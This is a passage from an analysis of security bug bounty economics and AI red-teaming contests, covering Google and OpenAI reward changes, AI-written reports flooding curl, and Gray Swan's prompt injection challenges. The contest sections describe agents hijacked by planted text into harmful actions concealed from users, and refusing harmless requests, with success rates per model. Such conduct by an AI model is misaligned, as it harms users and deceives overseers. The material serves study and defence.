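To calculate elasticities, Wang and colleagues used the average reward that Google actually paid per bug, not the maximum on the price list. High-merit bugs rose from 1.50 to 4.67 a month, an increase of 211.11%. The average reward for them rose from $5,064 to $13,017, or 157.05%. The elasticity is therefore

211.11 ÷ 157.05 = 1.34

Bugs of high or critical severity rose from 9.88 to 15.33 a month, or 55.05%, while their average reward rose from $2,292 to $7,558, or 229.80%:

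55.05 ÷ 229.80 = 0.24

The elasticity was 0.206 for all bugs and 7.24 for Tier 0 bugs. The figure for all bugs is close to what Sridhar and Ng had found on HackerOne with different data and methods.

These estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval for high-merit bugs runs from 0.36 to 5.39, so high-merit reports may have grown more slowly than the reward or several times faster. For high-severity bugs, it runs from 0.08 to 0.58. The Tier 0 interval is widest, at 2.20 to 32.44, because Google had received only a handful of Tier 0 bugs before the increase, so a few extra reports produced a very large percentage change. The Tier 0 estimate supports the view that researchers responded strongly, but 7.24 is too imprecise to use for budgeting.

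The average payment per bug is also an imperfect measure of the price increase, because it can change for other reasons. In the comparison programmes it rose by 76% even though Google had not changed the price list, presumably because the mix of bugs and the reviewers' decisions varied. In the main programme, a researcher who switched from an ordinary application to a Tier 0 product would also have raised the average. The calculation treats that rise as part of the price increase, although it is partly a response to it. This may be one reason why the elasticity for high-severity bugs is so low.

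A low elasticity makes additional bugs expensive. Judging by the averages, Google spent about $53,000 a month on rewards in this programme before the increase and about $202,000 after it. The extra $149,000 or so bought about 13 more bugs a month. Each cost roughly $11,500 because Google also paid more for the 35 or so bugs that it would probably have received anyway. That is poor value for a company that only wants to find more bugs, but it may be very good value if one of the 13 would have let somebody take over Google accounts.

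It also matters whether Google's own engineers would have found the same bugs a few weeks later. Wang and colleagues could not test this, and call it a major open question.

### Veterans, newcomers and two kinds of researcher

Veterans and newcomers both contributed to the rise in high-value bugs. Wang and colleagues defined veterans as people who had sent at least one report before the reward increase. Veterans' share of all bugs stayed about the same, but they found more Tier 0 and high-merit bugs than before. Apparently, they could already find such bugs but had been spending their time on something else.

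About as many people sent their first report each month after the increase as before it, and most newcomers never find a bug that Google accepts. But the later arrivals included a small group who were much more productive. Wang and colleagues compared what newcomers found in their first six months and saw several strong performers after July 2024, so the result is not due to one exceptional person. None of the most productive newcomers had come from the other Google programmes in the study.

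The new researchers who reported bugs after Google raised its rewards may have been experts whom the old rewards had not attracted, ordinary newcomers who worked harder because the pay was better, or people who had previously hunted bugs for other companies. The data can't separate these explanations. If most of them switched from hunting bugs for other companies, some of Google's gain came at the expense of those companies' security.

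Wang and colleagues explain the pattern by distinguishing professional from incidental researchers. Professionals earn much of their income from security research, so they compare rewards when choosing where to spend their time. Incidental researchers come across bugs while using Google's products for other reasons, or look for them as a hobby. Their reward has to be large enough to make writing a report worthwhile, but raising it further makes little difference because they can't choose to find more bugs by accident.

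This would explain why the total changes so little when rewards rise. Wang and colleagues believe that most participants are incidental researchers, whom a tripled reward hardly affects. It also fits what is known about unpaid reporting, since someone who finds a leak by chance needs an address to report it to and some legal protection more than $100,000. But the distinction between the two types is an interpretation, which Wang and colleagues inferred from how many bugs people found, without information about their jobs or incomes.

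The gains may not last. Tier 0 and high-merit bugs seemed to taper off later in 2025, possibly because researchers had already found the easier ones. By then, too much else had changed for anyone to be confident about the cause.

### Why the results may not carry over to AI safety

Google's reward increase excluded the kind of report closest to an AI safety finding. Those reports go to the abuse programme, which the study used as one of its two comparison groups because its rewards had stayed the same. The study therefore provides no direct evidence about what happens when a company pays more for safety findings.

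In 2025 Google added AI products to the abuse programme, and researchers found more high-merit bugs there, with most of the increase in those products. Having something new to examine may have led researchers to find more of these bugs, as a higher reward did elsewhere, although better AI tools could also have helped.

The supply of flaws also differs between ordinary software and AI models. Each bug Google fixes leaves one fewer to find, which may be why the best bugs became scarcer. Jailbreaks may never run out in this way, as Google has argued, so a higher reward could bring in many more reports (a high elasticity) while the company gains little from the extra spending.

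Researchers' response to a change in rewards would also be harder to measure in AI safety programmes. Wang and colleagues could separate valuable bugs from trivial ones because Google had graded them by tier, severity and merit. Safety programmes are still deciding what to accept. OpenAI's safety bounty excludes issues that are easy to find or already widely known, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026), and staff have to judge what counts as easy. If OpenAI lowered its 50% threshold for agent hijacking to 20%, it would probably accept more reports for the same reward. A before-and-after study would have to separate the effect of money from the effects of changing the acceptance rules and replacing the model, which developers do every few months.

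In July, OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak in its private biology programme from $25,000 to $50,000. At the same time, it turned the programme from a campaign about one model into an ongoing one and extended it to GPT-5.6. If more people succeed now, it will be hard to tell whether the reason is the larger reward, more time or a model that is easier to jailbreak.

The people who find safety flaws may also differ from those who find security bugs. Someone with no security training can notice that a chatbot is encouraging a user's delusions, and may report it without knowing that a bounty exists. If most good safety findings come from people like that, higher rewards will do little to increase their number. If they come from specialists who spend weeks trying to break a safeguard, higher rewards might have an effect more like the one Google saw for Tier 0. Nobody has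 published the data needed to tell which is the case.

### OpenAI's new rewards in November 2026

On 2 November 2026, OpenAI announced a new reward scheme for its security bounty in the post *Rewarding defenders with bigger bug bounties*. Each of the scheme's several parts gives researchers a different incentive.

The base rates are meant to attract more effort overall. OpenAI sets a reward range for each severity level, and the midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average, according to Help Net Security. OpenAI now pays up to $30,000, before bonuses, for a critical flaw in ChatGPT, the Codex coding tool or the API platform. The base maximum for exceptional critical flaws remained $100,000.

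OpenAI kept its top base reward and raised the levels below it, almost the reverse of Google, which raised its top reward most and left the bottom of its table nearly unchanged. If OpenAI's researchers responded as Google's did for high-severity bugs, with an elasticity of 0.24, a 300% increase in the average payment would mean about 72% more such findings. The range based on Wang and colleagues' interval is 24% to 174%. The response could be larger at OpenAI because its earlier payments were rather low by competitors' standards, as Punto Informatico noted, and some professionals may have been ignoring the programme.

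Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI adds 15% to a reward when the researcher proves the flaw with a reproducible demonstration. OpenAI reasons that a reliable demonstration isolates the bug and shows engineers when an attacker could use it and what damage would follow. Because the bonus is a percentage, it adds $4,500 to a $30,000 reward but only $150 to a $1,000 one, so it gives researchers the least incentive to improve reports of minor flaws, which they are most likely to write in a hurry. Clubic mentions the growing number of unreliable AI-written reports as background, but OpenAI has not presented the bonus as a response to them.

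The loyalty programme has five tiers, with larger bonuses at the higher ones, which gives experienced researchers a reason to stay. Keeping them seems sensible, because veterans produced many of the additional high-value bugs at Google. However, Wachs found that researchers on HackerOne tended to concentrate on fewer companies over time anyway, so OpenAI may pay some people for loyalty they would have shown without a bonus. The bonus also does nothing for an expert who has never reported to OpenAI before, and newcomers like this contributed a lot at Google.

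Short campaigns with their own bonus pools direct researchers to newly launched features, which are likely to have more flaws. Walshe and Simpson found that a new programme can receive as many as 20 valid reports a day, and Sridhar and Ng found that programmes receive fewer as they age, though adding new software to the scope may slow the decline. A campaign on a new feature gives an old programme a small increase in reports like the one it had at launch, and gets outsiders to examine the feature before many attackers have had time to.

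The $172,000 maximum comes from multiplying all the bonuses together. In OpenAI's example, an exceptional flaw earns the base maximum of $100,000, a multiplier of 1.30 because the feature is new, and another of 1.15 for the quality of the report. The researcher is also in the top loyalty tier, named "31337" (hackers' spelling of "elite"). Punto Informatico gives the total as $171,925, which implies a loyalty multiplier of 1.15:

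$100,000 × 1.30 × 1.15 × 1.15 = $171,925

If the lowest tier adds nothing, a first-time reporter with the same flaw and an equally good report would earn $149,500. Clubic notes that the maximum is an illustration and that OpenAI has not paid it to anyone.

Clubic's other example is a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click. Its reward rises from $6,500 to $51,577, which is a $30,000 base reward with the same three bonuses applied. The higher base accounts for most of the increase, and a researcher who qualifies for none of the bonuses would still get more than four times the old amount.

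OpenAI also applied the new rates to reports it had received but not yet paid for. It promised to make up the difference in the base and loyalty awards for bounties it had paid in the previous 30 days. Without such a promise, people who had just reported a flaw would have earned less than if they had waited, and some researchers might delay reporting the next time they expected an increase.

The increases apply to security flaws. If the $7,500 limit on rewards for safety findings that Quinn reported in March still stands, the top security reward has risen from about 13 times that limit to about 23 times, counting bonuses.

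## What it costs to check reports now that AI can write them

AI has made reports very easy to write, but staff still have to check every one. AI companies publish little about this work, so the best evidence comes from ordinary software. The fullest record comes from curl, a free program and software library for transferring data over the internet, which runs in phones, cars and online services. Daniel Stenberg, who founded and still leads the project, has published its figures for years.

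### Where the time goes

At Google, security engineers triage each report and pass real problems to the teams responsible for the affected products. One report can give those teams several bugs to fix, but most give them none, according to Wang and colleagues.

A correct report creates more work. In *The pressure*, Stenberg says that at curl he confirms the claim, judges its importance, writes a patch, finds out when the flaw entered the code, writes a public advisory, and keeps the reporter and the security team informed.

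A false report can take hours too. On 28 December 2023 someone reported a memory error in curl, in good English and with a proposed fix. Stenberg read the code three times in 19 minutes, found nothing wrong and asked where the error was. He closed the report that afternoon, after getting several invented answers that probably came from a chatbot. Earlier bad reports had taken him little time because he could recognise them at once. AI has also made reports longer. One that Stenberg mentions in *[Daniel's week] December 27, 2025* was 736 lines long.

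Stenberg (2025) estimated in *Death by a thousand slops* that three or four members of curl's seven-person security team worked on each report, each for 30 minutes to three hours. That is 1.5 to 12 person-hours per report.

### Why weak reports are worth sending

For someone who cares only about the money, sending a report pays if

chance of acceptance × reward > cost of writing the report

Suppose the reward is $1,000 and writing the report by hand takes an evening that the writer values at $100. The report is worth sending only if its chance of acceptance is above 10%. If a chatbot can write it for $1, a chance of just over 0.1% is enough. The sender doesn't pay for the checking, so it makes no difference to him that a hopeless report costs the company $100 to reject. Turso, a database company that closed its bounty in May 2026, said that a bad report took perhaps a minute to generate and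 hours to read and answer, according to IT Brew's *Is AI decimating the bug bounty industry?*

For the company,

cost per valid finding = reward + (cost of checking one report ÷ share of reports that are valid)

If a check costs $100 and 20% of reports are valid, staff check five reports for each valid one, at a cost of $500. If only 2% are valid, they check 50, at a cost of $5,000. With a $1,000 reward, the total cost of the same finding rises from $1,500 to $6,000. Raising the reward can increase checking costs as well as payouts, because it makes less promising reports worth sending.

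The formula assigns the same cost to every check, but staff can close a clumsy report faster than a plausible one. It also leaves out the cost of fixing flaws, which applies to all true reports and only to those.

### Bad reports in 2025, better ones in 2026

In *[Daniel's week] November 28, 2025*, Stenberg counted 86 reports to curl in 2024 and 140 in the first eleven months of 2025. The share that the project confirmed as vulnerabilities fell from almost 13% to below 6%. So curl had many more reports to check but confirmed fewer vulnerabilities, about 11 in 2024 and at most eight in 2025.

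Stenberg classed only 28 of the 2025 reports as "AI slop", meaning careless machine-written text, up from six in 2024. Even without them, the confirmed share would have been only about 7%. He suspects that AI misled many of the other reporters too, mainly because he can think of no other reason for such a decline.

In January 2026 curl received seven reports within 16 hours, none of which identified a vulnerability, according to Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability reports*. The project stopped paying rewards on 31 January because Daniel Stenberg, its lead developer, wanted to remove the incentive to send in made-up flaws. Since April 2019 its bounty had paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws. For much of that time the money had come from the Internet Bug Bounty, a crowdfunded programme on HackerOne, so curl saved little by ending the rewards.

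HackerOne compared curl with other open-source programmes that paid bounties, including those for Ruby, Node and Rails. Over the previous year, reports to curl had risen sharply, while reports to the others had stayed flat or fallen slightly. This complicates Stenberg's view that money was a large part of the problem, and he doesn't know why curl fared worse.

Reports dropped after the rewards ended, but curl had also moved from HackerOne to GitHub, which may have confused some senders. On 1 March, curl returned to HackerOne, still without rewards, and soon received more reports than ever. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and that 15% to 16% were confirmed. Almost every report still showed signs of AI use, but invented flaws had nearly disappeared. In an informal poll, people from more than two dozen other projects, including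 Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told him they had seen the same trend.

Better AI tools are the most likely reason for the increase in good reports. Ending the rewards can't explain the increase, though doing so might have discouraged bad reports. The increase also suggests that cash may matter little once a report takes almost no effort to produce, since public credit for finding a flaw in curl may be reason enough to send one.

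By the formula, curl now spent about as much time checking reports for each valid finding as it had in 2024, but the total workload grew because there were far more findings. By late spring the project was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. By Stenberg's earlier estimate, checking that many reports takes at least 10 hours a week and possibly more than 80, not counting the time needed to fix the flaws. Few of the flaws were serious. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg (2026) announced fixes for 22 flaws in the 14 October release, and curl rated one of them high severity, its first since 2023.

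Google's experience with its open-source bounty sounds quite different. In March the company complained about a surge of AI-generated reports (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). Some described an invented way to trigger a flaw, while others described real coding mistakes in places where they could do little harm. On 1 October Google stopped taking reports of product flaws through this programme, though it still accepts reports about the software supply chain. According to TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program*, Google said the "vast majority" of automated submissions were not valid and promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

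The two accounts may disagree less than they seem to. About 84% of the reports that Stenberg praises don't describe vulnerabilities either. He values many of them because they identify ordinary bugs, but Google may count such reports as invalid. Google was also still paying, so people had a reason to send reports even when they were unlikely to be valid. Google has not published counts that would show how much either difference matters.

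HackerOne paused new submissions to the Internet Bug Bounty on 27 March 2026 because researchers using AI were finding flaws faster than open-source projects could fix them. False reports should have been a small burden, since the programme paid only for flaws that a project had already confirmed, fixed and made public. In May the programme was still paying for older reports, but at much lower rates. Lyons (2026), in *HackerOne takes an axe to its bug bounty rewards*, reports that the reward for a medium-severity flaw had fallen from $1,843 to $297. At least one researcher who had reported a flaw months earlier received the lower amount.

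Intel suspended a bounty that paid up to $100,000 per flaw. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google freezes open-source bug bounty program*, experts suspect that AI-written reports were the cause, but Intel has not confirmed this.

### When companies search with AI themselves

Companies can run the same kinds of tools on their own products. Google's PageBreak agent has found more than 500 flaws of one common type in its web applications, according to Keverenge, and other agents scan hundreds of millions of lines of the company's infrastructure code. Microsoft fixed 79 flaws in its March 2026 update and 966 in its September update. TechRadar links the rise to Mythos, an Anthropic model that Microsoft began using in about April, though the totals don't show who found each flaw.

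Outside research becomes less rewarding when a company's own tools find flaws first, because an outsider's report of the same flaw is usually an unpaid duplicate. The company also has less reason to pay well for flaws it would soon have found anyway. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties*, Google lowered its Chrome rewards in spring 2026 and raised some for Android. Its Android program now gives priority to flaws that are harder for AI tools to find. The top reward, for a remote attack on the Pixel phone's security chip, rose to $1.5 million. A few experts may do better under such a scheme, but people who mostly run a scanner and forward the results will probably do worse.

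AI developers also offer their tools to other organisations, which then have to check the results. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* describes an Anthropic service that scans important open-source software. On 5 November it sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. The maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and one was so wrong that the proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about. The 11% confirmation rate was below curl's average for 2026, partly because the project had raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability. The scanner mostly found real bugs but often mistook them for vulnerabilities. Ordinary bugs made up 80% of its findings, compared with about 43% of other reports earlier in the year.

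An earlier review gave a similar result. A security engineer from the company Trail of Bits spent a week on curl's code in cooperation with OpenAI, presumably using its models, and listed 22 issues. When Stenberg wrote, curl was treating one of them as a confirmed vulnerability *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*.

Fixing flaws may create more work for outsiders. In August 2026, 1Password's research group found that 49.3% of the AI-written patches it tested left open at least one existing line of attack, according to TechRadar. Researchers already use AI to search each new set of curl fixes for mistakes and related flaws. OpenAI also plans an AI-powered "security sprint" with outsiders, according to *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026).

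### Whom each remedy shuts out

Companies can reduce the number of weak reports in several ways, but each also keeps out some people with real findings.

| Remedy | Weak reports it discourages | People with real findings it may exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Removing cash | Those sent only for money | Professionals who live on bounties |
| Deposits | Those with little chance of acceptance | People who can't spare or easily send the money |
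| Reputation thresholds | Those from new or previously unsuccessful accounts | Newcomers, however skilled |
| Automated checks | Those without a working demonstration | People whose finding is hard to reproduce |
| Private programmes | Those from anyone without an invitation | Researchers the company doesn't know |

By November 2026, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, nearly all of them after it stopped paying cash rewards. But most were minor, and Google's reward increase suggests that money matters most for the flaws that are hardest to find. It's impossible to tell from curl's figures whether a large reward would have brought in more of those. As a compromise, GitHub has given merchandise instead of money for low-risk findings since May, according to IT Brew.

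**Deposits.** If the sender loses a deposit when staff reject the report, sending it pays only if

chance of acceptance × reward > cost of writing + (chance of rejection × deposit)

With a $1,000 reward and a $50 deposit that is returned only if the report is accepted, a report that takes almost no effort to write needs about a 5% chance of acceptance to break even. One with a 2% chance would lose money on average, while one with a 20% chance would still have an expected profit of $160. Stenberg considered charging reporters a small fee but decided against it, because international payments and disputes would create more work and some people with real flaws to report would stay away. A deposit also gives the company a financial reason to reject reports. That would be a particular problem for AI safety findings, because researchers often can't tell in advance what a company will accept. Someone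 who merely notices a chatbot behaving dangerously is also unlikely to risk $50 to report it.

Node.js, a system for running JavaScript, introduced a minimum score on "Signal", HackerOne's measure of reputation. It later paused its bounty for lack of money (*Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*). A threshold gives established researchers a reputation to protect, but they can still send false reports. The person who sent curl the imaginary memory error in 2023 had a decent reputation on HackerOne.

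In March Google began to require stronger proof for some open-source reports, such as a demonstration in OSS-Fuzz (its automated testing service) or a fix the project had already accepted. The rule quoted in CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) is about what evidence a report contains, whether a person or an AI wrote it, although the article presents the rule as a ban on AI-generated reports. HackerOne has added AI tools that help customers validate reports, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*.

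Requiring proof works well against invented flaws but is much less effective against real but trivial ones, because AI can now produce a working demonstration in "a prompt or two", as Stenberg puts it. OpenAI's bonus for reproducible demonstrations has the same weakness. Reports of flaws in AI systems would be especially exposed to this problem, because software could generate hundreds of working variants of one jailbreak, making duplicates even harder to identify. Repeating an attack automatically is also easier than judging whether the model's answer was harmful.

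A private programme works only if the company chooses its researchers well, and an outsider who finds a serious flaw still needs another way to report it.

Curl has also tried two methods that don't screen reporters. It took no vulnerability reports in July 2026, and the maintainers came back rested. Stenberg knew of no harm from the break, though he couldn't rule out that attackers had benefited. Since 26 October curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, so anyone can help check and fix them. Attackers can read the reports too, a risk the project accepts only for less serious flaws. An AI company could hardly ask for public reports of working jailbreaks, because anyone could use one until the company found a way to block it.

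## How a prize contest for AI flaws works

A prize contest avoids much of the checking that wears out bounty staff, because the organiser decides in advance what counts as a success and software does most of the scoring. Gray Swan has published papers on two such contests. The first, the AI Agent Red Teaming Challenge, ran for a month in spring 2025 with $171,800 in prizes, and Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, describe how it worked. The second lasted three weeks, offered $40,000 and tested only indirect prompt injection. Its results appeared in March 2026 in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*

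### From choosing the models to handing over the data

Sponsors fund a contest and help decide which models entrants will attack and what those models must not do. In 2025 the sponsors were the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The 22 models came from eight developers. Some had not yet been released, so their developers could learn about weaknesses before customers encountered them. Anthropic proposed the second contest, and Meta helped develop its scenarios.

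The organiser then turns the forbidden behaviours into test environments. In each of the 41 scenarios in the second contest, an agent had an ordinary task, such as checking a user's email for anything urgent. The entrant controlled one piece of text that the agent would read, and tried to use it to make the agent take a specific harmful action, such as marking a message about a contract deadline as read so that the user would miss it. In 18 scenarios the agent used tools such as a shop's ordering system, in 15 it worked on code, and in eight it operated a computer through screenshots and mouse clicks. Gray Swan simulated the surroundings, so a successful attack harmed no real user.

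Entrants then make their attempts. Gray Swan gave each entrant a different set of false names for the models, so that they would not all focus on a famous model or the first in the list. In 2025 it released new behaviours every week, which gave latecomers a chance and kept early leaders working. In the second contest, entrants could try an attack as often as they liked and ask for a score only when they thought it had worked.

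In 2025, AI judges gave instant verdicts on whether an attempt had succeeded. Experts from the UK institute and its American counterpart calibrated them and ruled on appeals. The second contest used two kinds of judge. A program checked whether the agent had taken the forbidden action, and a language model scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria. One criterion was always concealment, meaning the reply must not reveal to the user that anything had gone wrong. An attack passed only if it scored above 7 on every criterion. Most scenarios used both judges, and seven used only the program. The language model never saw the entrant's own text, so entrants had less opportunity to manipulate the judge instead of the agent.

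The way the organiser divides the prizes shows entrants where to put their effort. Gray Swan's rules page for the 2025 contest, *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, defines a success as a "break" and divides the prize fund into five parts.

| Reward for | Total | How Gray Swan divided it |
|---|---|---|
| Most breaks | $86,000 | By rank, to between 40 and 100 people depending on the leaderboard |
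| Every break | $45,000 | Three pools of $15,000, each shared equally among the breaks it covered |
| Being first to break all of a wave's behaviours on one model | $25,800 | $300 each time |
| Showing that a model refuses harmless requests | $10,000 | $500 each to the top 20 |
| A newcomer's first break | $5,000 | $100 each to the first 50 |

The fourth row guards against a model that never breaks a rule because it refuses everything, which makes it useless. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives an example from a different test, in which Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra resisted most injections partly because it did so little. In one of the two test sets, it completed only about 22% of users' tasks even when nobody was attacking it, compared with 83% for Reflection's own model.

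Finally, the sponsors get the data. After the second contest, Gray Swan gave each participating lab the attacks on its own models and on models with openly available weights. The British and American government institutes received everything. The public got the test software and 95 attacks on a Qwen model. Those attacks were chosen because they had failed against every closed model.

Gray Swan also benefits from the data entrants produce. According to Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, the company uses it to train two of its products, an automated attacker called Shade and a filter called Cygnal. In the 2025 rules, Gray Swan had told entrants that it "doesn't train our defenses on your attacks". Either the policy changed later or the promise was narrower than it sounds.

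### The 2025 agent challenge

Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 (about 3.4%) succeeded. Zou and colleagues give a higher overall success rate, 12.7%, because they divide successes by user sessions, and one session can contain many attempts. The table shows their rates for attacks typed directly to the agent and for attacks hidden in material it read.

| Forbidden behaviour | Direct | Indirect | All |
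|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% | 17.1% |
| Adopting a conflicting goal | 7.0% | – | 7.0% |
| Producing prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% | 8.9% |
| Taking a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% | 15.9% |
| All | 5.7% | 27.1% | 12.7% |

Hidden instructions worked almost five times as often as direct ones, and the gap was widest for prohibited actions, which can do the most damage outside the conversation. Entrants succeeded against every model on every kind of behaviour they tried. Anthropic's Claude models resisted the attacks best. OpenAI's o3 was added late, which may have made it look weaker than it was, presumably because entrants had already refined their attacks on other models.

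The researchers used a stricter judge than the contest's to select 4,700 of the successful attacks, then replayed them against 19 models. Models broke their rules on 20% to 60% of behaviours when given one attack per behaviour, and most failed on nearly all behaviours when given ten. The models that failed included two that had not been in the contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini. Because every attack had already worked against at least one model, these rates apply to an attacker who starts with a collection of tested attacks. Someone starting from nothing would do worse.

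More capable models were only slightly harder to break, if at all. GPT-4.5 was much larger than GPT-4o and scored better on tests of ability, but it was not correspondingly harder to break.

### The indirect prompt injection contest

The second contest's 464 entrants had 271,588 chats with the 13 models. They submitted 67,634 of those chats to the judges for scoring, and 8,648 succeeded. The headline rates cover 37 of the 41 scenarios, leaving out four that Gray Swan used to try out the format before the main rounds.

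| Model | Developer | Share of chats in which the attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 8.5% |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | 4.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 0.5% |

The other eight models fell between these two extremes, though OpenAI's GPT-5 models, like Claude, were hijacked much less often than most. Entrants found at least one working attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios, and on Claude Opus 4.5 in 13. Overall, attacks succeeded most often against agents that used tools, in 4.8% of chats, and least often against coding agents, in 2.5%. Gray Swan suspects that the coding scenarios, which it built from real transcripts, looked more like the models' safety training data.

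The overall rate was 3.2% of chats. If Gray Swan had divided by submissions instead, it would have been 12.8%, which is close to the 2025 figure but measures something else. So the two contests can't show whether agents became safer between them. The second contest also required concealment, tested different models and used scenarios that were harder to compare.

The concealment rule also affects the comparison between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of chats and hid it from the user in about 53% of those, which gives the 8.5% in the table. Claude Opus 4.5 hid the action in only 24% of the chats where it took it, so its 0.5% in the table implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of chats. By the contest's measure, Gemini was about 17 times as vulnerable as Opus. But deleting a user's files can harm the user even if the agent admits it, and if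 the harmful action alone had counted, Gemini would have been about eight times as vulnerable.

Success rates also depend on which people attack which models. Entrants could switch freely between models and scenarios, and the 50 most active people accounted for about 88% of the activity. Most models had between 130 and 160 different attackers, and those with more attackers did not have systematically higher success rates, so uneven attention is unlikely to have caused the gap between Gemini and Opus. But a few skilled people who preferred one model could have caused the difference between Sonnet's 1.0% and Haiku's 1.3%.

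These rates all come from conditions that differ from ordinary use. Attackers could see the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for, unlike a stranger planting text on a website. Gray Swan asked developers to switch off the filters that some run around their models, and most of the models ran without the extended reasoning that customers can turn on. But entrants had only one chance to influence the agent in each attempt, so they could not build up an attack over several steps. Gray Swan regards its rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-step attacks.

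The models in the table are no longer the newest. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) gives results from a later Gray Swan benchmark of 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. When the attacker had 15 attempts, the success rate was 2.0% against Claude Opus 5 and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. With one attempt, it was 0.2% against Opus 5. Someone whose agent reads one dubious web page therefore faces a much smaller risk than someone an attacker can target repeatedly.

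### The $300,000 contest of October 2026

On 20 October 2026, Gray Swan opened its largest contest, Indirect Prompt Injection Black, which Reflection AI calls a public bug bounty. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored $300,000 in prizes and that Gray Swan would release new scenarios weekly until 2 November. The prize fund was seven and a half times that of the contest published in March.

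Because entrants attacked deployed agents with their safeguards on, a successful attack is evidence about the product as well as the model inside it, which answers one of the main objections to the earlier results. Attacks on such agents are also harder to set up, and Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do the work. The company runs private arenas for testing models without safeguards, where vetted participants sign non-disclosure agreements.

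A human entrant has to direct each agent under test. Gray Swan bars entrants from this contest and later ones if they ignore an agent that has started doing things it shouldn't. The main reason seems to be safety, since an agent capable enough to be worth attacking might also escape its test environment. Gray Swan and outside testers therefore try to escape from each environment themselves, and the company monitors what the agents do in it.

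The rule may also help keep the competition fair. Gray Swan already required entrants to write their attacks by hand in 2025. Since then, automation has caused trouble in capture-the-flag contests, where people compete to solve hacking puzzles. The security firm OtterSec complains in *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund* that new AI models solve most of the standard puzzles on the first try and that the contests have become "pay-to-win". A contest for AI flaws would have the same problem if the prize went to whoever could afford to run the most software.

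Gray Swan does not seem to have published any results yet. Reflection's technical report, published in November, describes the company's model as taking part but gives no figures from the contest. On 1 December, Gray Swan (2026) announced 17 public safety benchmarks, including one on indirect prompt injection, and said they drew on the work of its more than 23,000 contest participants. Until Gray Swan publishes the number of entrants and successes, outsiders cannot tell whether the larger fund brought in more effort or better attacks.

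### How much work a prize buys

A simple model gives an idea of what to expect. Suppose that *n* equally skilled people compete for one prize, *V*, and that each person's chance of winning equals her share of everybody's effort. If she puts in work worth *x* dollars and the others put in *Y* between them, her expected profit is

V × x ÷ (x + Y) − x

She should keep working until one more dollar of effort adds exactly one dollar to her expected winnings, which happens when

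V × Y ÷ (x + Y)² = 1

Because the entrants are all alike, the others put in *Y* = (*n* − 1)*x*. Substituting this gives

effort per entrant = (n − 1)V ÷ n²

total effort = (n − 1)V ÷ n

With a $10,000 prize, ten entrants each put in $900 worth of time, or $9,000 in total. A hundred entrants each put in $99 worth, or $9,900 in total. Ten times as many people do only 10% more work because each has a smaller chance of winning and so does less. Each of the hundred wins $100 on average, which leaves a profit of $1 after subtracting the $99 worth of time.

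In this model, the sponsor gets work worth slightly less than the prize, however many people enter, and doubling the prize doubles the effort. The elasticity of effort would therefore be 1, compared with about 0.2 for the number of bugs reported to Google after it raised its rewards. But the first figure measures effort and the second measures bugs reported, and twice the effort may not find twice as many flaws. The model also measures only hours worked, so it leaves out the variety of entrants' ideas. A hundred people who each spend an evening may think of more kinds of attack than ten people who each spend a fortnight, so a sponsor might reasonably prefer the larger group.

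**Unequal skill** reduces effort. With the same $10,000 prize, two equally good entrants each spend $2,500. If one needs twice as long to get the same results, the weaker one has only a one-in-three chance of winning, and both cut their spending to about $2,222. The stronger entrant can spend less because her rival is less of a threat. The effect is stronger with more people. Once ten equally good entrants are competing, anyone who needs over 11% more time than they do for the same results would lose money by entering. Real entrants don't know one another's abilities so precisely, and many enter anyway, but the model offers one possible explanation for why a few dozen people might do most of the work.

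**Several prizes** keep more people trying. A single large prize gives somebody in thirtieth place no reason to continue, but money spent on lower places leaves less for the top, where it might have persuaded the best entrants to work harder. Microsoft's $10,000 fund paid only the top four teams. Gray Swan's 2025 fund paid people down to hundredth place, and its pools for every break spread the money even more widely. Those pools follow the formula above almost exactly, except that the formula gives the share of the pool an entrant is certain to receive, rather than her chance of winning all of it.

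The shares could be small. In Gray Swan's example, 3,000 breaks in the first pool would make each worth $5. The company counted only the first 15,000 breaks, so each could have been worth as little as $1 if that limit applied to each pool separately. It paid only people who had earned at least $100 in total and carried smaller balances over to future contests. Both contests paid an average of about $86 per entrant ($171,800 among almost 2,000 people, and $40,000 among 464), but a typical entrant in 2025 must have received much less because a large part of that year's money went to leaderboard prizes.

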